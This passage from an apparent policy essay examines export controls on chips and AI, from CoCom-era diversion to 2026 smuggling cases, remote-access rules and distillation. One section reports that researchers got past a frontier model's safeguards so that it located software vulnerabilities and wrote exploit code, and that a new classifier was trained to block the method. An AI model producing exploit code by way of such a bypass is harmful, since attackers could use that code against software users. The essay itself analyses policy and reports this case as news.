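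A chipmaking machine also still depends on its maker after delivery. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at their customers' factories to replace parts and recalibrate tools. Some experts quoted in ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* suggest that without this help, all the tools in China's most advanced factories could stop working within a year. That may underestimate Chinese engineers, who have had years to prepare. Still, a servicing ban would affect machines that China already owns, whereas in 1982 Washington had little control over a turbine once it had shipped.

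European laws that forbid companies to obey Washington may also have less effect now. In 2018 the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, and the EU barred European companies from complying with them. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway because it could not risk losing access to American banks and investors. Those were financial sanctions, but an equipment maker that needs American components would face a similar choice.

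Europe has more ways to retaliate, though. American chipmakers depend on ASML's most advanced machines. Since 2023 the EU has also had a law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, under which it can restrict trade with a country that puts economic pressure on a member. Chen reports that France's trade minister told Bloomberg that "all European Union instruments remain available", but promised that Paris would not react impulsively.

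### Compulsion and consent

*Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), by the Washington advocacy group FDD Action, argues for compelling allies because the bill would close the gap between American and allied controls. Pressure has worked on the Dutch before. They criticised American restrictions in 2023 but introduced their own that year and have tightened them several times since, as Stan notes. A deadline would also limit the time China has to stockpile, although the proposed 240 days is longer than the delay that allowed it to stockpile in 2023.

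Opponents expect Washington to lose the cooperation it needs for everything else if it compels its allies. Only Dutch officials can inspect Dutch companies' premises or prosecute their managers, and a government that has asked Washington not to enforce the law may not look very hard for violations. Compulsion is therefore better suited to stopping ASML from selling large, traceable machines than to finding small components that pass through several traders.

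A single act of compulsion does not necessarily destroy a regime. CoCom survived the pipeline dispute, and its members tightened their controls later in the decade, especially after the Toshiba scandal. But Reagan withdrew the sanctions within five months of extending them, so CoCom's survival does not show what would have happened if he had kept them. In both the Toshiba case and the 2023 agreement, allies changed their rules in response to threats that Washington had not fully carried out.

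The MATCH Act would make the threat more credible by leaving officials less choice about carrying it out. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the president could always exempt an ally that kept trading with the Soviet bloc, and allied governments knew it. The new bill allows one short extension, after which Washington could lift its controls only for an ally that had adopted equivalent ones. Reagan ended the pipeline dispute by accepting much less than he had demanded. Under the MATCH Act, a president who wanted a similar settlement would have to go back to Congress or decline to enforce the law.

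## Leakage of goods through third countries

Even if an ally enforces every control on the list, the goods can still reach the target through diversion, in which the buyer named on a licence sells them to someone else. Diversion usually happens in a third country, where the supplier's inspectors have little authority and local customs officers have little reason to look for it.

### How a shipment goes astray

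In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the men allegedly steered $2.5 billion of servers to a company that could not store or use so many. Brokers then sent most of them on to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the defendants also allegedly prepared for inspections by putting manufacturers' labels and serial numbers on replica servers that did not work, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during a visit.

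On 8 December the prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Sam Shao. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) identifies him as an electronics executive working for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Shao allegedly used companies he owned to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The charges are unproven, and at least one of the Super Micro defendants is awaiting trial.

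The table follows a shipment of this kind from the seller to the real user.

| Stage | How the parties hide the diversion | What could stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | A front company buys in its own name | The seller checks who owns the buyer and whether it could use so many chips | A smuggler can set up a new company within days |
| Export | The buyer gives a false statement about the final user | Officials compare the order with licences, invoices and shipping records | Forged papers can agree with one another |
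| Transit | An agent relabels the goods | Customs officers open the crates and ask for a re-export permit | Officers can open only a few shipments |
| Supposed destination | Staff show inspectors replicas | Inspectors switch the servers on and test them | Visits are costly and intrusive |
| Real user | The chips run in an undeclared data centre | The chips' response times show that they are too far away | A chip that stays offline sends no response |

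The first check is the cheapest, but it depends on companies that profit from the sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly, some through server makers and some through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a later resale only if they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Official guidance, however, requires them to follow up warning signs and forbids deliberate ignorance.

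### CoCom's certificates

CoCom tried to prevent diversion with paperwork. For instance, a British company that wanted an American computer first obtained an import certificate from its government by promising to bring the computer into Britain and not to send it elsewhere without permission. The American seller attached the certificate to its licence application. When the computer arrived, British customs could issue a delivery verification, which went back to the American licensing office.

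This could reveal that a shipment never arrived, but not that it was re-exported after delivery. Galeev and Sastry note that of CoCom's 17 members, only the United States controlled re-exports, and that the committee often lost track of goods after they left the factory.

Smugglers also used countries outside the export-control system. In 1983 Digital Equipment, an American computer maker, had a licence to sell a powerful VAX computer to a company in South Africa. The buyer was a front for Richard Müller, a West German dealer, who shipped the equipment north towards the Soviet Union. West German and Swedish customs officers seized much of it in Hamburg and Swedish ports after the Americans alerted them. A few years earlier another West German, Werner Bruchhausen, had used front companies in California to buy chipmaking equipment for Soviet customers. American customs agents intercepted one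 of his consignments, filled the crates with sand and let them continue to Moscow.

### Bargains with the neutrals

Austria, Sweden and Switzerland traded with both blocs, and their neutrality kept them out of CoCom. The United States made their access to American technology depend on what they re-exported.

Switzerland gave way first. In 1951, when its industry needed materials made scarce by the Korean War, it promised Washington in the unpublished Hotz-Linder agreement that it would limit its strategic exports to the Soviet bloc. It later issued import certificates like those of CoCom's members.

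Austria and Sweden acted against re-exports of sensitive technology in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration was threatening to restrict high-technology sales to countries that let goods through. In 1984 a subsidiary of Sweden's Ericsson paid a fine of about $3 million because Soviet air traffic controllers had received a Swedish system with controlled American parts. Austria changed its foreign-trade law at the end of that year to let it stop re-exports of sensitive foreign technology, and Sweden adopted rules with a similar purpose in 1986.

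Washington also offered a reward in 1985, when Congress allowed the president to give a country outside CoCom the same licensing advantages as a member if its controls were comparable. Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland had all qualified by the early 1990s. Their governments could describe the new rules as a way to protect their own companies' supplies, which was easier to reconcile with neutrality than joining an embargo.

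The bargains changed neutral countries' laws, but the effect on smuggling is unknown. Nobody had a count of the shipments that got through, and dealers could move their business to Hong Kong or Singapore.

### What the Soviet Union obtained

In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that about a thousand KGB agents worldwide were working on this by the early 1980s. Some sixty were based at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and a hundred at the embassy in Tokyo. They bribed customs officials, placed agents in Western companies and set up dummy firms. An unclassified 1985 CIA report described a central list in Moscow of more than 3,500 requests a year, of which Soviet collectors filled about a third.

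The CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology that the Soviets possessed. His figure included information that the intelligence services had gathered openly, so it does not measure smuggling. It also leaves out technology that the Soviets wanted but failed to get.

In the best-known estimate of the damage, the US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Its main evidence was the Farewell papers, internal documents that an officer of Directorate T had passed to French intelligence.

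The Pentagon had good sources, but it also had an interest in finding a rapidly shrinking lead, which strengthened its case for wider controls and stricter enforcement. KGB officers may also have exaggerated in the papers, since they had every reason to make their acquisitions look valuable to Moscow. Even if the gap did narrow, that doesn't show why, because Soviet engineers also learned from published research and legal purchases, and did work of their own.

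By contrast, in 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export-control effort, credited controls on electronics with contributing to an American lead of two to five years. His estimate and the later one each supported the argument being made at the time, first that controls worked and then that they needed strengthening. Even the size of the lead was evidently hard to measure, since Mountain's whole range is close to what the Pentagon later thought remained after a decade of theft.

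The Soviet effort was also wasteful. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that ministries and intelligence agencies often bid against one another. A truck factory, a military plant, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might compete for the same IBM computer. This pushed up the price and left some of the scarce machines with users who did little for Soviet military power.

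### Russia's imports since 2022

Economists can measure leakage much better for the coalition's controls on Russia, because they have detailed customs data from several countries and can compare controlled goods with similar goods that remained legal to sell.

*The Eurasian Roundabout* (2023), by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, economists working with the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, compares sanctioned and other goods exported from the EU, Britain and the United States to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine, these exports rose, and sanctioned goods rose more than others. A general boom in the region would have raised both, so the larger rise in sanctioned goods suggests that some were rerouted to Russia. But the extra exports were far smaller than the fall in direct exports to Russia.

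Larger flows went through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Kyiv School of Economics, 2024) traced them using Russian customs records that name the manufacturer as well as the country of dispatch. In the first ten months of 2023, Russia imported about $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods", the items most useful for making weapons. This was only about 10 percent less than before the controls, while imports of a wider group of critical components fell by 29 percent. Companies based in coalition countries made a large part of the battlefield goods, but few shipments came directly from those countries.

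Those totals are in dollars, and Russia was paying more for each item. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods sold to Russia rose by 87 percent on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sold elsewhere. If that mark-up had applied to all the battlefield goods in 2023, Russia would have received about half as many as before for almost the same money. The true fall was probably smaller, because mark-ups differed by product, not all the goods came from China, and a higher average price can partly reflect a switch to better models.

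Later enforcement had most effect when it reached the banks, which take smugglers much longer to replace than shell companies. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that China's exports to Russia of some fifty types of high-priority goods fell from a peak of more than $600 million that month to roughly half as much a few months later. The December figure may have been unusually high, and some traders later found smaller banks or routed payments through other countries.

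By 2023 China supplied about 90 percent of Russia's imports of these goods, up from about a third in 2021. The coalition had made Russia pay more for fewer goods and depend more heavily on China, but it had not closed the main route.

### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought AI chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Analysts calculate this equivalence by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, so a newer chip may count as two or more H100s.

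Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then raised it for undiscovered smuggling. Its central guess was that about a quarter of smuggled chips are discovered, but it considered rates from 10 to 80 percent. This produced a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of resellers in China by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

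The estimate depends heavily on the guessed detection rate. Each chip in a well-supported case counts as four smuggled chips if the rate is 25 percent, and as ten if it is 10 percent. Epoch's researchers based their guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may have little in common with chip smuggling.

Two earlier estimates are broadly similar to Epoch's, but the three are not independent. Grunewald and Fist estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. Zakaria started from the Grunewald and Fist figure, and Epoch took many of its assumptions about resellers from their work. Grunewald and Fist relied partly on 132 online listings for controlled chips in China, described by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The sellers' stated stocks implied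 about 100,000 H100s, though sellers can easily claim stock they don't have, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

The export-end count of 282,000 may also include some chips twice. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost nine-tenths of it, and in April Epoch treated them as separate because Megaspeed appeared to have other suppliers. The December indictment alleges that some of the Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed. The reseller estimate does not depend on either case.

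Customs data offer a partial check on smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler has reason to hide the shipment when leaving Malaysia but not when entering China, where selling these chips is legal. The gap of about $3.2 billion suggests smuggling but doesn't measure it precisely, because two countries' trade figures rarely match, partly since importers usually record where goods were made and exporters where they are going.

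Shipping records that openly name the chips show a much smaller trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million over six months, usually as part of larger contracts.

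### Prosecutors and customs officers

The prosecutions since 2025 follow a pattern of shell companies and false paperwork, which *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) traces through four federal cases. In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, starting in October 2022, the month the controls began. In October 2026 officers arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, another Californian business, over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly took the same route. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips electronically, notes that investigators in such cases reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later.

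A late prosecution can still break up a network and deter other smugglers, but the chips remain in China. In the Super Micro case, the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges became public.

Transit countries are better placed to stop goods on the way, and American pressure has led some of them to try, as it did Austria and Sweden. Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. Soon afterwards, Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025), and Malaysia introduced permits for exporting American AI chips later that year. In June 2026, its customs officers seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million at Kuala Lumpur airport. The paperwork described the servers as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian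 Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a second falsely declared shipment in October.

The two seizures together amount to less than 1 percent of the $3.2 billion gap in the trade data. But the seizures came after the permit rule, and most of the gap built up before it, so smuggling through Malaysia may have shrunk or moved elsewhere. Some of this smuggling now also serves Russia. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that offer Russian buyers restricted Nvidia chips from warehouses in Hong Kong, including one that claims to get them from Malaysia.

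BIS, which enforces the American controls, is small for this task. In 2023 it had one export-control officer stationed abroad to cover all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Its budget was about $191 million in 2025. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, less than a fifth of what the servers in the Super Micro case alone cost. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this larger budget would close the gap, and favour checks that companies or accredited auditors could carry out.

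### Checking where a chip is

Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that current controls give officials no way to follow a chip after its sale. The most developed remedy estimates a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which answers using a secret key that only that chip holds. A signal covers about 200 km of ordinary optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip can be at most about 1,000 km away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is some 2,600 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

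A chip's owner can delay its reply to make the chip seem further away, but that only arouses suspicion. Making it seem closer is harder, because a smuggler would need a faster or straighter connection than the inspectors had assumed, or control of the trusted server. Inspectors can guard against fast connections by assuming signals travel at the full speed of light. Even then, a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds.

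Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Engineers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own version for its newer Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

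The check works only when a chip is installed and connected, so it cannot track chips in a warehouse or on a ship, or chips that a smuggler keeps offline. A missing response is informative only if officials know that the chip should respond, which requires a register of chips and their owners. Chips already in China without the software would be unaffected.

Inspectors could also ask an owner to send in a few randomly chosen chips, perhaps to the nearest American embassy within 48 hours. If a fraction f of the owner's chips has left the country and inspectors request n of them, the chance that at least one is missing is

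1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If an owner has diverted half its chips, asking to see five chosen at random gives a 97 percent chance of discovery. If it has diverted a tenth, 30 requests give a 96 percent chance, but if it has diverted only a hundredth, reaching 95 percent takes about 300. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a front company like the one in the Super Micro case, but poor at catching a real data centre that sells a few of its chips. It also works only if a smuggler cannot fly the requested chip back in time or pass off another chip under its serial number.

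### How much leakage is too much?

The harm from a leak depends on how many items the target needs. Eight milling machines from Toshiba were enough to worry the US Navy for years. AI developers need tens of thousands of chips, and a country that wants to match American companies needs millions.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, while five American companies owned over 70 percent. Its figures imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents and a Chinese total of about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production. The table adds smuggled chips to the Chinese total but keeps the world total fixed, because chipmakers' sales already include them.

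| Smuggled chips (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Smuggled share of China's total | China's share of the world total | Five US companies' compute relative to China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 0% | 5.5% | 12.8 times |
| 290,000 (low) | 1.49 million | 19% | 6.8% | 10.3 times |
| 660,000 (central) | 1.86 million | 35% | 8.5% | 8.3 times |
| 1.6 million (high) | 2.8 million | 57% | 12.7% | 5.5 times |

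On the central estimate, smuggling raised China's computing power by more than half, but the five American companies still had about eight times as much. If the aim is to keep China's total well below America's, leakage on this scale weakens the controls without defeating them. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the computing power added since 2022 at about 10 percent. That figure is not directly comparable because it comes from customs records and counts chips by country instead of by owner.

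Smuggling also raises prices for buyers. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a mark-up similar to what Russia pays. Buyers go without the manufacturer's normal support and may receive their chips in scattered batches.

The same leakage looks far more serious if the aim is to keep any Chinese developer from training a frontier model. Even the low estimate of smuggled chips would supply almost nine clusters of 32,500 H100s, and the central estimate about twenty. Each cluster would be enough for a 90-day training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Many of the chips are spread among small buyers, so a developer would have to gather them in one place and connect them. But one large diversion could be enough, since the Super Micro case alone involves up to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

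American policy has since made smuggling less important to China's total computing power. A January 2026 rule could permit legal sales of up to one million H200-class chips, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank IFP. An H200 has the same peak computing speed as an H100, so those sales could add more computing power than the central estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

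## Controlling rented computing power and AI models

A Chinese developer can use Nvidia chips without smuggling them by renting them in Malaysia. The chips reach a Malaysian data centre legally and stay there, while the developer sends its data over a network and gets a trained model back. Customs officers cannot inspect this exchange because no goods cross a border. The same is true when someone copies a model's weights as a file, uses a foreign company's model through an app, or trains a new model on that model's answers.

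Export law has long covered software and technical data sent abroad, but American officials treated renting computing power differently. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to January 2009, when BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, advice it repeated in 2014. BIS also took the view that a foreigner could use a program on an American server remotely without an export taking place, as long as they could not download it and received no code.

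### Renting chips abroad

Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to a third country, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. Alibaba therefore could not freely buy restricted chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could use another company's data centre there. The New York Times found that the company Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

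Washington took more interest in rented computing power after July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high as the latest American systems. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of also using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. BIS's enforcement staff then began to list the countries where Chinese companies were renting chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, notes that this was unusual for them because the renting was legal. It was also unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud contracts. The House had passed a bill to give it that power, but the Senate had not.

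The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 avoids this doubt by controlling the chips instead of the rental. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, and their subsidiaries. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one, or they risk losing their supply of new chips. Officials will judge applications case by case.

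Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the chip rules. That is about 758 H100s or 215 B300s. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the threshold is far too low to allow frontier training. It leaves more room for running a finished model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would fit in the memory of 35 H100s, and 758 could hold about twenty copies.

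A Chinese company might try renting 700 chips at each of fifty data centres. The rule counts sites together if they are "linked", meaning that their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Sites that train one model together must exchange data constantly, so they would probably count as linked, but sites that each run their own copy of a finished model might not.

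The rule also exempts recommender systems, the programs that choose products or videos for users of shops and social media. The same chips can train a language model, so a data centre's operator would have to know what its customer was using them for. The licence requirement applies to exports and to transfers in foreign countries, so it appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States.

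The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. In the 1980s, Washington similarly tied Austria's and Sweden's access to American technology to their control of re-exports.

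The Business Times reported a week after the rule took effect that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the company said it expected that gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power. If the pace of releases depends mainly on compute, a doubling of the gap would imply that about half of Moonshot's compute is abroad. But the forecast comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete cut-off, which case-by-case licensing may not produce. There are early signs that the rule has affected demand. Asian data centres have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent from its end-of-October level, to $7.19 an hour, though other customers may also have cut back.

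### Licensing a file

Model weights are much easier to move than chips. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up 2.8 terabytes. They would fit on an ordinary hard drive, and sending them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 37 minutes.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export advanced chips, or the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, to anywhere in the world (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect refusal. Most countries were in the middle tier, and each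 could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027 (a total processing performance of 790 million), with more available to companies that Washington had approved. The tiers divided the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle one.

The rule did not control published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because a buyer who was denied one could download the open-weight model instead. Each release of a more powerful open-weight model would therefore have reduced the number of closed models the rule controlled.

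American cloud companies would also have had to watch their customers. If a foreign customer trained a model on rented American chips and then sent the weights abroad without a licence, the cloud company might have aided the violation. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised cloud companies to ask whether the customer intended to export the model.

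Chip companies and several partner governments protested. In May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed the earlier one and, as Morrison Foerster notes, deleted the entry for model weights from the American control list.

Even if it had survived, the weights rule would have stopped few sales, because the leading American companies already keep their best weights private for commercial reasons. A licence would have mattered mainly when a company wanted to store its weights in a foreign data centre to serve customers there. The rule would not have prevented theft, because licensing controls only the transfers a company chooses to make.

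### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software weaknesses.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

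The government let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

In return, Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter as quoted by 9to5Mac. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also promises earlier access for government testers and a "significant compute allocation" for government research. Ten days before the order, President Trump had asked companies to voluntarily submit their models for testing 30 days before release. The Commerce Department used an export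 control to obtain similar commitments, though Anthropic says they built on nearly two years of earlier cooperation.

Every request to Fable ran on machines that Anthropic controlled or could cut off, so the company could withdraw the model worldwide in an evening. The same order could not have withdrawn a model whose weights were already public.

### Disputed reasons

The directive came after the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic called the finding narrow and said it involved only routine defensive work. It tested weaker models and reported that several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code.

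If so, a foreign attacker could have obtained equivalent help from a Chinese supplier, and refusing access to Fable would have prevented little. American officials used the same reasoning in the 1970s when they approved sales of machines that the Soviet Union could buy elsewhere. But Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, and its comparison covered only the method in the Amazon report. The government may have feared that other methods would expose more of Mythos's abilities, since Fable was built on the same model.

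Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless programming work more often. According to the company, testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a worldwide shutdown.

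Another explanation is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation, according to a report mentioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. Such a fear would explain the ban on foreigners better than the Amazon report does, because an American criminal could also have used the bypass it describes.

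The government did not publish the directive, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Hoefer sees two possible tests for such an order. Officials could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do more than existing models do, or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. The first test requires them to know what every other developer's models can do. The second is easier to apply, but it could cover almost every frontier model. A serious argument for the second test is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so officials who wait for proof may act too late.

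Hoefer also asks whether the government thought Anthropic was exporting the weights, the answers or the ability itself. The weights had not moved, and under the older BIS opinions on remote software, a foreigner who only used a program on an American server received no export. The order therefore departed sharply from past practice, and the government withdrew it before any court tested it.

### Allies lose access too

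The order placed the same restrictions on a British hospital as on a Chinese intelligence agency. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the EU lost it within days, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House. The exception of 26 June covered only American organisations. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied safety institutes and cyber defenders weakened preparations for shared emergencies. The G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give allies more secure access.

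*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that allied governments and businesses lost access to the models without warning and had no contractual remedy. It advises smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. After 1998, American rules similarly led one European satellite maker to design out American parts. Changing AI suppliers is easier than redesigning a satellite, because a customer can often switch by sending its requests to a different address.

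Competitors advertised the alternative almost at once. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that the Chinese developer Z.AI released its open GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and promoted it as free of borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and Japan's Sakana advertised one "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser consider these releases responses to the order. But training a large model takes much longer than a few days, so the order can have affected only when the models were released and how they were advertised.

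They also argue that the order locked American laboratories' engineers out of their best models, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. The share locked out must be smaller, because many foreign-born engineers have become citizens. Even so, a longer ban would have made it much harder for Anthropic to maintain the banned models.

For the next powerful release, GPT-5.6, the government asked OpenAI to limit access to vetted partners at first, rather than repeat the order (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A request lets the company decide how to carry it out, and it need not depend on nationality.

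### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of a closed model without access to its weights. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The result is usually weaker than the original, but the developer saves much of the work of finding good answers by trial and error. Each question can look like ordinary use, and the developer can spread them across many accounts.

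In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice in talks with the Americans in July. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

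Z.AI's experience suggests that distillation matters, at least for some companies. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026. According to a person quoted by The Business Times, it missed that date partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. It says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If that is right, losing access to American models' answers has delayed Z.AI's largest model but not stopped the company's progress.

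American developers have a stronger reason to block distillation than chip companies have to refuse sales. Nvidia loses revenue when it turns a Chinese customer away. Anthropic loses some fees when it closes a suspicious account, but it protects its lead over a competitor. In the supplier model, its profit from a sale, π, is small and much of the harm from selling falls on the company itself, so it may refuse even without a payment for refusing or a penalty for selling. Free riding can still occur, because a Chinese developer that Anthropic blocks can turn to whichever American company guards its models least carefully.

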